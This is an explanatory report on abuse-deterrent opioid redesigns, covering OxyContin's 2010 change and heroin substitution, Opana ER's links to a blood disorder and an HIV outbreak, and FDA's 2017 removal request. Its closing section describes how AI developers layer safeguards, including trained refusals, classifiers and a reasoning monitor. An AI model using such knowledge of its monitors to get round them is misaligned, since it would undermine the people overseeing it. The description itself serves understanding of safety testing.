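- No other change around 2010 hit the high-exposure states harder.

The survey supports the first assumption. Non-medical use fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been highest and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been lowest. By 2012–13, each extra point of exposure was associated with a fall of 0.8 points in non-medical use from the 2008–09 level. The fall was only 0.4 points when measured from the earlier surveys, so part of the drop in some high-exposure states may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad couple of years.

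Researchers can check the second assumption only for the years before the redesign, where it holds up well. Heroin deaths were at similar levels and on similar trends in high- and low-exposure states, and the correlation between exposure and the heroin death rate was just 0.019. The third assumption is the one critics dispute.

### Heroin deaths

Alpert and colleagues found that δ stayed close to zero until 2010, turned positive immediately afterwards and kept growing through 2013. To estimate the effect as a single number, they fitted a second model that allows a jump and a change of slope in 2011. They chose 2011 because pharmacies still had some old tablets at the end of 2010. The table gives the second model's results under different analysis choices.

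| Version of the model | Extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, per point of exposure |
|---|---|
| No controls | 2.2 |
| Controls for population and economy | 2.8 |
| Controls for state drug policies as well | 2.5 |
| Controls for non-medical use of all painkillers | 3.6 |
| Florida left out | 2.7 |
| Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia left out | 2.2 |
| Western states only | 2.7 |
| Exposure measured in 2004–05 only | 2.7 |
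| Exposure measured in 2008–09 only | 1.3 |

The first estimate and the one without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia are statistically significant at the 5% level. The last estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the one for western states is much noisier than the rest because it uses a quarter of the data. Still, every estimate is positive, and most lie between 2 and 3.

The gap in exposure between Illinois and Rhode Island is 0.89 percentage points. With the estimate of 2.5 deaths per 100,000 people for each point, that gap implies about 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island by 2013. This is large compared with the average rate before the redesign, which was about 1 per 100,000.

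Alpert and colleagues also divided the 2.5 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people by the 0.8-point fall in non-medical OxyContin use, which gives 3.1 extra deaths per 100,000 for each point. Since a one-point fall means roughly 1,000 fewer users per 100,000 people, there was about one extra heroin death a year for every 320 fewer people using OxyContin non-medically. If the true fall was 0.4 points, there was one for every 160.

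Heroin treatment admissions also rose more in high-exposure states. For each point of exposure, there were about 51 more admissions per 100,000 people in 2012, compared with 1.7 more deaths per 100,000. This suggests that many more people were using heroin, and that the rise in deaths did not come only from heroin becoming more dangerous. Most of the extra deaths were among people aged 25 to 64, with more among men than women and more among white people than other groups.

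The best-known claim from this study is that the redesign explains as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths. The national rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues calculated that it would have risen by only 21% without the redesign. The 21% is their estimate for a state with no non-medical OxyContin use. No such state existed, so they had to extend a straight line beyond the data. Comparing states can show that some did worse than others without this step, but estimating the national total requires it. The evidence that the redesign increased heroin deaths is therefore much better than the evidence for the 80% figure.

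### Deaths from all drugs

Even if the redesign increased heroin deaths, it could have saved lives overall by preventing more deaths from prescription opioids. Alpert and colleagues found only weak evidence that prescription opioid deaths fell. For prescription and synthetic opioids together, their simplest model estimated 1.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 for each point of exposure, but the estimate was not statistically significant and shrank to 0.3 with controls. The estimated fall was larger, and statistically significant in some versions of the model, when they counted only deaths that involved drugs such as oxycodone and hydrocodone and did not involve heroin, methadone or synthetic opioids.

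This comparison is harder than the one for heroin. Opioid deaths were already growing faster in high-exposure states before 2010, so the researchers had to guess how that growth would have continued. Death certificates also group oxycodone with similar opioids and don't identify the brand, which makes any effect on OxyContin deaths look smaller.

For deaths from all drugs combined, the estimates were positive in every version but never statistically significant. Alpert and colleagues concluded that the redesign "simply shifted deaths from one drug to another". That wording is too confident, because their data are consistent with an even exchange but also with a modest net rise or fall in deaths. They can fairly say only that they found no net saving of lives in the first three years.

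Evans, Lieber and Power's *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019) also found little short-term change in overdose rates beyond a shift in which opioids were involved. Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) quotes an economics working paper's conclusion that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". Establishing an exact one-for-one ratio requires a precise count of prevented deaths, which Alpert and colleagues could not get from similar records.

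### Was it the redesign?

A 2016 review by Compton and colleagues objected that the redesign could not be the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths rose slowly from 2007 but reply that this does not explain the sharp break in 2010. The two positions can be reconciled, since a growing heroin supply may have made switching possible and the redesign may have given people a reason to switch.

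The crackdown on Florida's pill mills is a more direct rival explanation, since it came within a year of the redesign and cut off buyers in other states. But leaving out Florida, or Florida and the two states where many of its tablets are thought to have gone, barely changes the result. Alpert and colleagues also found, using records of seized drugs, that heroin prices had not fallen more in high-exposure states than elsewhere. The recession of 2008 to 2010 had not hit those states harder either. Cocaine deaths did not follow the same pattern, as they might have if all kinds of drug use had been rising in high-exposure states.

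Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) report in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* that a 2021 analysis by Zhang and Guth found that most people who gave up OxyContin switched to generic oxycodone. Heroin deaths were highest in states where generic oxycodone use had been high, and overdoses from illegal opioids began to rise almost two years after the redesign. On this account, people turned to heroin when generic oxycodone became scarce.

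Alpert and colleagues show that heroin deaths tracked OxyContin use rather than painkiller use in general. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the survey data with each state's supply of oxycodone relative to hydrocodone. But the supply records don't separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, so this check can't distinguish between the two explanations. The survey questions name OxyContin, which favours the redesign as the explanation, provided that respondents knew which tablet they had taken.

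### The West Virginia study

Lundstrom and colleagues tested the rival explanation in West Virginia, which had the highest opioid prescribing rate of any state from 2006 to 2011. They analyzed 9,419 opioid deaths from 2005 to 2020 and federal records of oxycodone and hydrocodone shipments from 2006 to 2014. Most of the tablets shipped to the state were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone, not OxyContin.

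They asked which event best matched the moment when deaths began to move from prescription to illegal opioids. The candidates were the redesign in the third quarter of 2010, the peak in the number of tablets shipped, which they placed a year later, and the peak in the total strength of those tablets, in late 2012. For each date they fitted a line to the quarterly share of opioid deaths involving prescription opioids, let its slope change after the event, and did the same for illegal opioids. They then compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score of how well a model fits with a penalty for complexity. Lower is better, and by convention a gap of more than two points is meaningful. These are the scores when they allowed six months for each event to take effect:

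| Event | AIC, prescription opioids | AIC, illegal opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in number of tablets (2011) | −188.6 | −189.4 |
| OxyContin redesign (2010) | −185.5 | −185.6 |
| Peak in total strength (2012) | −178.3 | −180.7 |

The model based on the peak in tablets fits the deaths best, and Lundstrom and colleagues concluded that in West Virginia, shrinking supplies may have mattered more than the redesign. The gaps of 3.1 and 3.8 points mean that the observed deaths are about five to seven times as likely under the tablet model as under the redesign model, which is meaningful but not overwhelming evidence.

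A better-fitting date also may not identify the cause. The two leading candidates are only a year apart, and people who lose access to one drug may take longer than six months to become dependent on another and die from it. If falling supplies were the main cause, one might expect total strength to predict deaths at least as well as the number of tablets, but total strength did much worse than the redesign. The study also has no comparison state. It tracks shares rather than death rates, and the share of deaths involving illegal opioids can go up because fewer people die from prescription ones.

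Lundstrom and colleagues point to other evidence against the heroin explanation. In a large sample of people screened for drug problems, use of the opioids oxymorphone and buprenorphine rose after the redesign, while heroin use did not change significantly. In national survey data, people who had misused the old OxyContin had 58% lower odds of starting heroin than people who had misused other prescription opioids.

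The national comparison by Alpert and colleagues is still the stronger design, because it uses low-exposure states as a benchmark and its main result holds when West Virginia is excluded. But the West Virginia study is a good reason not to treat the redesign as the only cause. A person who could no longer crush OxyContin in 2010 may have found generic tablets for a year, then moved to heroin when those ran short. If that person died as a result, both the redesign and the shortage would have contributed.

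### Infections, arrests and theft

Someone who switches from snorting OxyContin to injecting heroin also takes on a risk of hepatitis C that snorting mostly does not carry. Powell, Alpert and Pacula (2019) and Beheshti (2019) both linked the redesign to a rise in infectious disease. Counts of overdose deaths, or of people snorting or injecting OxyContin, do not include these infections.

Substitution could also affect people who never took the drug. In *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates*, Zhao and Sun (2026) made the same comparison between states with data from 2001 to 2019. They expected that people who switched to illegal drugs would be arrested more often and some would steal to pay for the drugs.

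In their preferred model, each extra point of exposure was associated with 116 more drug arrests per 100,000 people in 2012 and 144 more in 2015, compared with an average of 477 before the redesign. These results are significant only at the 10% level, and the approximate 95% confidence interval for 2015 runs from 24 fewer arrests to 311 more. States typically differ by less than a full point of exposure. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about 32 more arrests, or 7%. Arrest numbers also depend partly on police decisions.

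The result for car theft is weaker still. It becomes significant at the 10% level only in 2016, six years after the redesign, and at the 5% level in 2018. Zhao and Sun suggest that people may have spent their savings before they began to steal, which is possible, but this explanation does not come from their data. When they ran the model with a false redesign date of 2006, it estimated a rise in car thefts of 146 per 100,000 after five years, twice the estimate for the real date. The false estimate was not statistically significant, but the model's ability to produce such a large effect without a redesign leaves little reason to trust its estimate for the real date.

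They found no significant effect on burglary or other theft once they allowed for earlier trends, and none on child maltreatment or food pantry use. State totals can easily miss such effects, because most children and most food pantry users have no connection to OxyContin, so the lack of a result is weak evidence that families were unharmed.

### When a barrier does net harm

A simple calculation shows how a barrier can reduce abuse of a product and still make things worse. Suppose each person who abuses the original product suffers one unit of harm a year. After the redesign, a share q of them stops, a share s moves to an option that is r times as harmful, and the rest continue unchanged. The average harm per person is then:

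(q × 0) + (s × r) + (1 − q − s) × 1 = 1 + s × (r − 1) − q

Each person who switches adds r − 1 units of harm and each person who stops removes one, so total harm rises when s × (r − 1) is greater than q.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 people:

| What they do after the redesign | People | Harm each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to a drug four times as harmful | 100 | 4 | 400 |
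| Continue unchanged | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,100 |

Twice as many people stop as switch, and abuse of the product falls by 30%. A study that followed only the product would report a clear success. Yet total harm rises by 10%, because the harm added by switching (0.1 × 3) is greater than the harm avoided by stopping (0.2). The redesign would have broken even if the other drug had been three times as harmful as the product (1 + q/s).

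The rule leaves out people who keep using the product in a safer way, so it makes the redesign look worse than it was. Many OxyContin users, for example, switched from snorting or injecting to swallowing. If a share m does this and their harm falls from 1 unit each to h, the redesign also removes m × (1 − h) units of harm, and total harm rises only when s × (r − 1) is greater than q + m × (1 − h).

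Nobody has a good estimate of all these numbers for OxyContin. In a survey by Cicero and Ellis that Alpert and colleagues cite, about 23% of 153 OxyContin users had moved to heroin and at most 3% had given up drugs. If we take those shares literally and leave out the term for safer use, total harm would rise even if heroin were only about 13% more harmful than OxyContin. But the respondents were in treatment for serious drug problems and were probably less able to stop than casual users.

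### Why the answer can differ from place to place

The shares in this calculation depend on what else people can get. Where heroin is cheap and dealers are close, s tends to be high. Interview studies that Lundstrom and colleagues cite found that people switched from prescription opioids to heroin because it cost less and was easy to find. Where crushable generic tablets are plentiful, people may switch to those. If they do, r is close to 1, and the redesign has little effect, good or bad, until the generics become scarce.

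Access to treatment affects the other side of the rule, because q should be higher if a person who finds the new tablet useless can start treatment that week. For this reason, Alpert and colleagues argue that treatment is likely to work better than a barrier on one product when substitutes are easy to get, and that restrictions covering several drugs at once may work better than a restriction on one. This is a sensible inference, but their study did not test it, because they did not compare states where treatment was easy to find with states where it was not.

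The harm from switching can also change afterward. US customs seizures suggest that heroin shipments grew by more than half between 2012 and 2015, and fentanyl seizures rose steeply from 2015 to 2017. Fentanyl is much more potent than heroin, and dealers often mixed the two. A person who moved to heroin in 2011 could therefore face a far higher r five years later without making a new choice.

### Existing users and people who never start

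The calculation so far covers people who were already abusing the drug when the tablet changed. A barrier might do more good for people who would have started later. A curious person who finds that a crushed tablet turns to gel may lose interest, never become dependent, and so never have a reason to look for heroin. Alpert and colleagues accept that the redesign could therefore work better in the long run. They add that it might suit countries where opioid problems are only beginning, because there are fewer existing users to push towards more harmful drugs.

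The invented example shows how long this could take. The redesign adds 100 units of harm a year among existing users. Suppose it also stops 20 people a year from starting, each of whom would have suffered one unit of harm every year afterwards. The harm prevented each year equals the harm added in the fifth year, and the running totals are equal in the ninth. This assumes that r stays at 4. If the other drug becomes more dangerous, it will take longer.

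Early evidence after the redesign showed little sign of such a turn, as the effect on heroin deaths was still growing in 2013. Alpert and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose, with 28% more deaths for each standard deviation of exposure in one version of their model.

Powell and Pacula later extended the work to 2017. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER, reports that they found the redesign had increased overall overdose rates in places where people had abused OxyContin. The 2018 paper had found no clear change in the total. The summary also reports that overdose deaths grew by 27 per 100,000 people after 2009 in the ten states with the most growth, and by less than one in the ten with the least. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the redesign's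 effect, because the states were ranked by how much overdose deaths grew, whatever the reason. Powell and Pacula were trying to work out how much of the gap the redesign could explain.

Fentanyl makes these later results difficult to interpret. It did not reach every state at the same time, and if it arrived first in states with high exposure, the comparison would wrongly count some fentanyl deaths as effects of the redesign. But if the redesign had enlarged the heroin market in those states, it would have put more people there at risk from fentanyl. The resulting deaths would be a consequence of the redesign, even though Purdue and FDA could hardly have predicted them in 2010.

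There is little direct evidence on whether the redesign changed how many people began misusing opioids. Zhao and Sun cite a 2020 study by Wolff and colleagues that found no significant effect on either heroin initiation or misuse of prescription painkillers. These results count against both the claim that the new tablet drove people to heroin and the hope that it kept them from misusing painkillers.

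## Opana ER: outbreaks, injection and removal from sale

After Endo redesigned Opana ER in 2012, many people who had snorted it started injecting it instead, whereas many OxyContin users had switched to other drugs after Purdue's redesign. Investigators linked the injecting of Opana ER to a cluster of a rare blood disorder in Tennessee and an HIV outbreak in Indiana.

### Why oxymorphone favours injection

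Only about 10% of a swallowed dose of oxymorphone, the opioid in Opana ER, reaches the bloodstream, or about 4 mg from a 40 mg tablet. An injected dose bypasses the gut and liver, so all of the roughly 10 mg that Endo's chemists recovered from a new tablet in one test would reach the blood.

Other opioids lose less of their strength when people swallow them. Brooks (2017), in *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA ER*, a presentation to FDA's advisers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), listed doses that relieve pain equally well:

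| Opioid | Swallowed | Injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine | 30 mg | 10 mg | 3 |
| Hydromorphone | 7.5 mg | 1.5 mg | 5 |
| Oxymorphone | 10 mg | 1 mg | 10 |

This helps explain why two similar barriers had such different results. The body absorbs swallowed oxycodone fairly well, and more than half of the former OxyContin snorters and injectors Cicero and Ellis interviewed had switched to swallowing it. People who could no longer snort Opana ER had much less reason to start swallowing it.

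FDA noted anecdotal reports of people injecting oxymorphone in the 1960s and 1970s, long before Opana ER existed. Endo sold the drug as Numorphan from about 1960 and withdrew the tablets in 1982, for what it called commercial reasons.

### A blood disorder in Tennessee

On 13 August 2012, six months after the new tablet went on sale, a kidney specialist told the Tennessee health department about three unexplained cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP). In this disorder, clots form in the smallest blood vessels, using up platelets and breaking red blood cells. It affects about one person in 100,000 a year and is often fatal if untreated. All three patients injected drugs and lived in the same rural county.

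*Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* (Marder, Kirschke and colleagues, 2013) describes the investigation that followed. By the end of October, the health department knew of 15 patients, none of whom had died. Fourteen said they had injected the new Opana ER, and that they had last done so within two days of going into hospital.

That alone doesn't implicate the tablet, because everyone in the area who injected drugs might have been using it. The investigators therefore ran a case-control study, which compares the past behaviour of people who are ill with that of similar people who aren't, called controls. This design suits rare diseases, because following drug users until enough of them fell ill would require a very large group and a long time. The controls were 28 patients at a methadone clinic in eastern Tennessee who had injected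 drugs in the previous six months.

| | Injected the new Opana ER | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disorder | 14 | 1 |
| Controls | 8 | 20 |

The odds of having injected the new tablet were 14 to 1 among the patients and 8 to 20 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

(14 / 1) / (8 / 20) = 35.0

When a disorder is this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks. If the controls were typical of the population the patients came from, people who injected the new tablet were about 35 times as likely to develop the disorder as people who injected other drugs.

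The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.9 to 312.1, because only one patient had not reported injecting the tablet. A second such patient would have cut the odds ratio to about 16. Even so, the lower end of the interval is almost a fourfold increase in the odds. The one patient who had not reported injecting it had told health-care providers about using Opana ER, but not the investigators, so the true figure may have been 15 out of 15.

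The choice of controls is a bigger worry than the sample size. Opana ER may have been more popular in the patients' communities than among people at the clinic. If 20 instead of eight of the 28 controls had injected it, the odds ratio would have been 5.6, which is too small to rule out chance in a study of this size.

Marder and colleagues also considered other explanations. Seven patients had sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause similar blood problems. Excluding them reduced the odds ratio to 17.5 (confidence interval 1.8 to 166.0). Adulteration by a dealer seemed unlikely, because at least two patients had collected their tablets from a pharmacy and the affected communities were probably too far apart to share a single illegal source.

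FDA scientists later tested this explanation by injecting guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients and no opioid. The animals' red blood cells broke down and their kidneys were damaged, and the harm increased with the dose. According to FDA, the main cause was polyethylene oxide, the polymer that hardened the tablet and formed the gel. Together with the Tennessee study, this is good evidence that the abuse-deterrent formulation itself made people ill.

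The new OxyContin also contains the polymer, so the polymer can't be the whole explanation. Scrip's *FDA Moves On Endo’s Opana ER Unlikely To Sweep Up Other Opioids* reports more than 60 cases of the disorder with Opana ER and only a few with OxyContin. Differences in the polymer or in how people prepared the tablets might explain the gap. FDA's advisers suggested that people injected Opana ER so often, and in such large volumes, that the polymer could build up in the body.

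None of the tests that FDA later recommended for deterrence claims was designed to find this danger, because even the simulated injection trials leave out the tablet's inactive ingredients. Marder and colleagues cite an early hint of the danger, a 2004 study in which injecting polyethylene oxide lowered rats' platelet counts.

### HIV in Scott County

On 23 January 2015, Indiana's health department began investigating 11 HIV infections in Scott County, a rural area that usually had fewer than five a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reported 135 diagnoses by 21 April in a community of 4,200 people, about one for every 31 residents. The total eventually reached 235, according to WKNO's *Indiana Needle Exchange That Helped Contain A Historic HIV Outbreak* (2021). Nearly 200 of those infected lived in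 Scott County, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana County Hit by HIV Outbreak Could End Needle Exchange*.

Of the first 135 people, 108 said they injected drugs, and all 108 named oxymorphone as their drug of choice. They injected four to 15 times a day, with up to six other people at a time, and often shared syringes. More than four fifths of the 135 also had hepatitis C. Genetic tests on virus samples from 159 patients later showed that 157 of the infections were closely related, so a single strain had spread rapidly among people who already knew one another.

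The county was poorly equipped to deal with the outbreak. Conrad and colleagues mention only one health-care provider in the immediate community, and 19% of the county's residents lived in poverty. Indiana law had not allowed needle exchanges, which give people clean syringes in return for used ones. Governor Mike Pence declared a public health emergency on 26 March, two months after the investigation began, and approved the state's first exchange. He said at the time he did not support needle exchange as an anti-drug policy.

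People who shared equipment to inject Opana ER could spread HIV only if one of them already had it. Twelve of the 15 Tennessee patients had signs of hepatitis C, which spreads the same way, but none had HIV. The redesign could still have made an HIV outbreak more likely by leading more people to inject, or by leading them to inject more often and share equipment more.

CDC and Indiana University researchers looked for both effects in the summer of 2015. They held 25 private interviews and four group discussions with local people who injected drugs. Brooks reported several ways in which the drug and its new design had raised the risk of infection:

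- **Hardness:** People who could no longer crush the tablet for snorting moved to injecting. One said, "I'd rather snort than shoot."
- **Gel:** The tablet needed so much liquid that even a quarter of one filled several syringes. A single session usually meant two to four injections.
- **Price:** A tablet cost up to $200, so people pooled their money and shared a piece.
- **Short effect:** Oxymorphone wears off within hours and the withdrawal is severe, so people injected again several times a day.

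Price and short effect would have mattered with any oxymorphone tablet, but Endo added the hardness and the gel. The gel is the more troubling of the two. Endo meant it to prevent injection, but people who injected anyway handled shared equipment more times because of it. *Prescription opioid injection among young people who inject drugs* describes similar repeated injections in New York City with extended-release and abuse-deterrent pills in general, and much less repetition with powdered heroin.

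### Which tablet were people injecting?

This account assumes that people in Scott County were injecting the redesigned tablet, but the first official report suggests otherwise. In it, Conrad and colleagues wrote that people most often used 40 mg tablets "not designed to resist crushing or dissolving", which would describe generic copies of the original Opana ER. If they were right, the redesign had much less to do with the outbreak.

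Brooks's later evidence is more convincing on this point. The interviewers had photographs of the different tablets, but most people could describe the 40 mg Opana ER tablet accurately without them. The interviewees also complained that the tablets were like hard plastic, which fits the new version. Their complaints about the gel are weaker evidence, since the original also formed a thick gel in Endo's laboratory. In a separate survey of 148 people who joined the new needle exchange early on, 131 said they were injecting Opana ER. Conrad and colleagues were writing three months into an emergency, when interviewers had not yet reached everyone.

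We still can't tell from the interviews how many people would have started injecting without the redesign. Most interviewees came through the needle exchange, so people who gave up the drug because of the harder tablet were unlikely to be among them. People were also already injecting Opana before the redesign. In a New York State hepatitis C outbreak that Brooks dates to 2011, it was the prescription opioid that people most often reported injecting.

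### What the national data showed

FDA gave its advisers nationwide figures in March 2017. The post-redesign periods in those figures run from mid-2013, once the new tablet had fully replaced the old one, to mid-2016.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-centre calls about Opana ER abuse that involved snorting or inhaling | 34% | 21% |
| Poison-centre calls about Opana ER abuse that involved injecting | 7% | 29% |
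| Opana ER users entering treatment who injected it | 17.2% | 38.1% |
| Everyone entering treatment who injected Opana ER | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Injecting reports from people entering treatment, per 100,000 doses dispensed | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The first three rows are shares of Opana ER abuse, which can be misleading. If half the people who snort a drug stop using it, the share who inject it will rise even though nobody has started injecting. The last two rows don't have this problem, and they also show an increase. But the "before" figures for people entering treatment cover only the last six months of 2011.

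Poison-centre calls about snorting fell from about 12 a quarter to three, while calls about injecting rose from about two to four. If the redesign caused both changes, injecting would have to be more than four times as harmful as snorting for the shift to do net harm. It easily could be where people share syringes and HIV is spreading. These counts are only a rough guide, because no route was recorded for about a fifth of calls and sales of Opana ER were falling over the same years.

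It is harder to tell whether overall abuse of Opana ER rose or fell. Endo submitted a study of people whom clinics and other services had assessed for drug problems. These are the numbers who reported abusing Opana ER in the past 30 days, by any route, in the three years before the redesign and in the three-year period afterwards:

| Area | Before | After | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 400 of 4,695 (8.5%) | 1,250 of 20,964 (6.0%) | −30% |
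| All other states | 1,170 of 201,771 (0.58%) | 425 of 147,114 (0.29%) | −50% |
| Whole network | 1,570 of 206,466 (0.76%) | 1,675 of 168,078 (1.00%) | +31% |

The rate fell in both Tennessee and the rest of the country, but rose in the network as a whole. Tennessee, where abuse of the drug was far more common, supplied 2% of the assessments before the redesign and 12% afterwards. The overall increase therefore comes from a change in where the assessments took place, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

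FDA's reviewers partly addressed this by looking only at the 53 sites that took part in every quarter. The rate at those sites moved in the opposite direction, rising from 0.65% to 1.04%, although the mix of people could change within those sites too. Misreporting adds to the uncertainty. After the redesign, another 532 people said they had abused the *original* Opana ER, which Endo had stopped selling. The figures above exclude them, but some had probably taken the new tablet or a generic.

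The evidence for a shift from snorting to injecting is stronger than the evidence for any of these totals. Among people who abused Opana ER, injecting became more common and snorting less common in Tennessee, in the other states, and at the 53 constant sites. Endo's study found no such shift with the comparison opioids.

### Endo's objections

Endo argued that the data were unreliable because OxyContin's redesign in 2010 had pushed people towards Opana ER, and because generic versions of extended-release oxymorphone had arrived around the time of Endo's own redesign. Endo also called the jump in injecting in Tennessee an anomaly. Harris Rotman, an Endo vice president, told the advisers that injecting had since stabilised there and was stable or falling elsewhere, according to Scrip.

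Interviews in Scott County support the OxyContin argument. Some of the people interviewed had snorted OxyContin, switched to snorting Opana ER when the OxyContin tablet changed, and begun injecting when Opana ER changed too. FDA's data also show that injecting of Opana ER was rising before 2012. An influx of OxyContin users could explain why more people were abusing Opana ER, but it doesn't easily explain why they switched from snorting to injecting after the second redesign. For these users, the harm came from two successive redesigns, and a study of either product alone would have missed part of the cause.

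The generics are a more serious problem for FDA's case. They copied the original Opana ER, so they give some idea of what would have happened without the redesign. In Endo's study, people injected generic extended-release oxymorphone at about the same rate per tablet dispensed as the new Opana ER, which suggests many people might have ended up injecting oxymorphone anyway. The comparison is imperfect because some people may have learned to inject on the new tablet and then bought generics, and because respondents often confused the products. In the treatment-centre survey, the reported abuse rate for the quick-acting version of Opana was 140 times the rate for Opana ER, which FDA called implausible.

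Tennessee was unusual. In 2015, pharmacies there dispensed 18.5 prescriptions for extended-release oxymorphone per 1,000 residents, almost twice the rate in North Carolina, the next highest state. But calling Tennessee an anomaly doesn't help Endo much, because infections spread locally and one county can have a severe outbreak while the national average stays flat.

Endo's study could not have detected the HIV outbreak in Indiana. Its network had no sites in the state before or after the redesign, and it collected a total of ten assessments in neighbouring Kentucky. The poison-centre data had better coverage, and Indiana ranked fourth among the states for Opana ER abuse calls per resident, behind West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee. Those calls indicated where to look, but not that HIV was spreading.

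FDA epidemiologist Jana McAninch considered the data "compelling" evidence that the redesign had caused a shift from snorting to injecting among people who abused Opana ER. She thought it was unclear whether more people were injecting the drug than would have done so without the redesign. Her assessment seems right, but the unresolved question matters more for public health.

### Was the shift foreseeable?

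At the same meeting, an FDA pharmacologist said that the laboratory and trial findings "might predict a shift" to injection. The shift was harder to predict in 2011, when FDA approved the tablet, than his remark suggests. He relied partly on extraction tests that FDA's laboratory ran in the summer of 2016 and on a trial of snorting. Scrip reports that Endo's January 2016 application included a snorting study that FDA had requested. If this was the same trial, FDA had neither the test results nor the trial results when it approved the tablet.

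FDA did have other warning signs. Pharmacologists already knew that the body absorbs little swallowed oxymorphone, the original label warned against injecting the tablet, and Endo's application contained the one comparison in which the new tablet released far more of its drug than the old one. Anyone could have asked, without a trial, what people would do if they could no longer snort a drug that is weak when swallowed. FDA's guidance warns companies about shifts between routes of abuse, but the draft came out more than a year after the approval, and the final version appeared in 2015.

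By 2013, FDA had evidence from actual use of the new tablet. It had warned the public about the blood disorder in October 2012. In May 2013, when it refused to block generic copies of the original tablet, it wrote of the "troubling possibility" that people were injecting the new version more than the old. Indiana's investigation began 20 months later.

FDA could have called its advisers together in 2013 to ask about stronger warnings or limits on who could prescribe the drug. Those measures need less proof than withdrawing an approved painkiller, which would have been hard to defend with the thin market data available then. FDA planned a meeting for 2016 but canceled it after Endo dropped its label application. Because the discussion of whether the tablet was safe to sell had been tied to the company's request for a marketing claim, it was delayed another seven months.

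### The vote and the request

The advisers met on 13 and 14 March 2017 and voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. Scrip reported 27 members, so one presumably abstained. Some in the majority wanted the drug off the market because it offered patients nothing unique, while others would have accepted new warnings or a rule that doctors try other drugs first.

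They also recognised that people might switch to generic oxymorphone if Opana ER were removed. Some members thought this would be an improvement because snorting a generic worried them less than injecting Opana ER. FDA's figures gave this view limited support, since people were already injecting the generics at similar rates. In Endo's laboratory, the generics had also released more of their drug for injection than the new tablet did. The blood disorder was a stronger reason for removal, since the tablet's inactive ingredients were the likely cause.

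FDA requested the removal on 8 June 2017 (some reports give 9 June). It was the first time the agency had taken steps to remove an opioid from sale because of the consequences of abuse. FDA did not formally withdraw its approval then, but said it intended to if Endo refused. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency would act when an opioid's risks outweighed its benefits, both for patients and "in regard to its potential for misuse and abuse". A drug could therefore lose its place on the market because of harm to people who had not been prescribed it.

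Endo agreed to FDA's request on 6 July. It stopped making the tablets at once and said it would ship none after 1 September, according to Pink Sheet's *Opana ER*. *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the company expected a charge of about $20 million. Opana ER had brought in $158.9 million in 2016, less than half of its 2011 sales, and Endo had already dismissed the sales force for its branded painkillers. The company still maintained that the drug was safe when patients used it as intended, but it had little money at stake in contesting the request. The case therefore doesn't show how long a manufacturer with a more valuable opioid could resist.

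### Generics and Remoxy

FDA's request covered only the reformulated brand, which was designed to deter abuse. That version left the market, but the request did not apply to generic copies of the original tablet, which companies were still selling in March 2017.

Deterrent designs still had support. Three days before Endo's announcement, the Center for Lawful Access and Abuse Deterrence, an advocacy group, petitioned FDA to require makers of conventional opioids to switch to deterrent formulations within three years or leave the market. Opana ER is a good argument against such a rule, at least if it treats all opioids alike, because a barrier that suits oxycodone may be dangerous on a drug that people gain little from swallowing.

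FDA became more wary of new designs. Pink Sheet reported that Opana ER had changed the agency's thinking, as shown by its later review of Remoxy, an extended-release oxycodone product that FDA had already turned down three times. Remi Barbier, chief executive of Remoxy's developer, Pain Therapeutics, accused the agency of changing its requirements again and said that comparing his product with Opana ER "borders on slanderous".

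Barbier's complaint about timing was fair, since a company can't design its early studies around a danger that the regulator recognises only later. People who swallow oxycodone also absorb much more of it than people who swallow oxymorphone, the drug in Opana ER, and that poor absorption did most to make injecting Opana ER attractive. But FDA had good reason to ask about injection before approving another tamper-resistant opioid, even one whose main selling point was something else. With Opana ER, it had left that question until after approval, and the tablet stayed on sale for more than five years.

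## How AI safeguards are tested before release

Large AI companies try to find the weaknesses in their safeguards before release, whereas those in Opana ER were found afterwards. The companies attack their own models, pay other people to do the same, and give outside testers early access.

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and people reach it over the internet. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can add safeguards at several points.

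Trained refusals belong to the model itself. The developer trains it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon.

Filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs that read the request, the answer or both, and block anything they classify as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the filters built by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its researchers wrote a "constitution" defining harmful and acceptable content, used it to generate many artificial examples, and trained two filters on them. One checks requests, and the other checks answers while the model is still writing them. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the constitution and generate new examples. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a monitor that follows the model's reasoning and stops the conversation if it becomes harmful, according to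 Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

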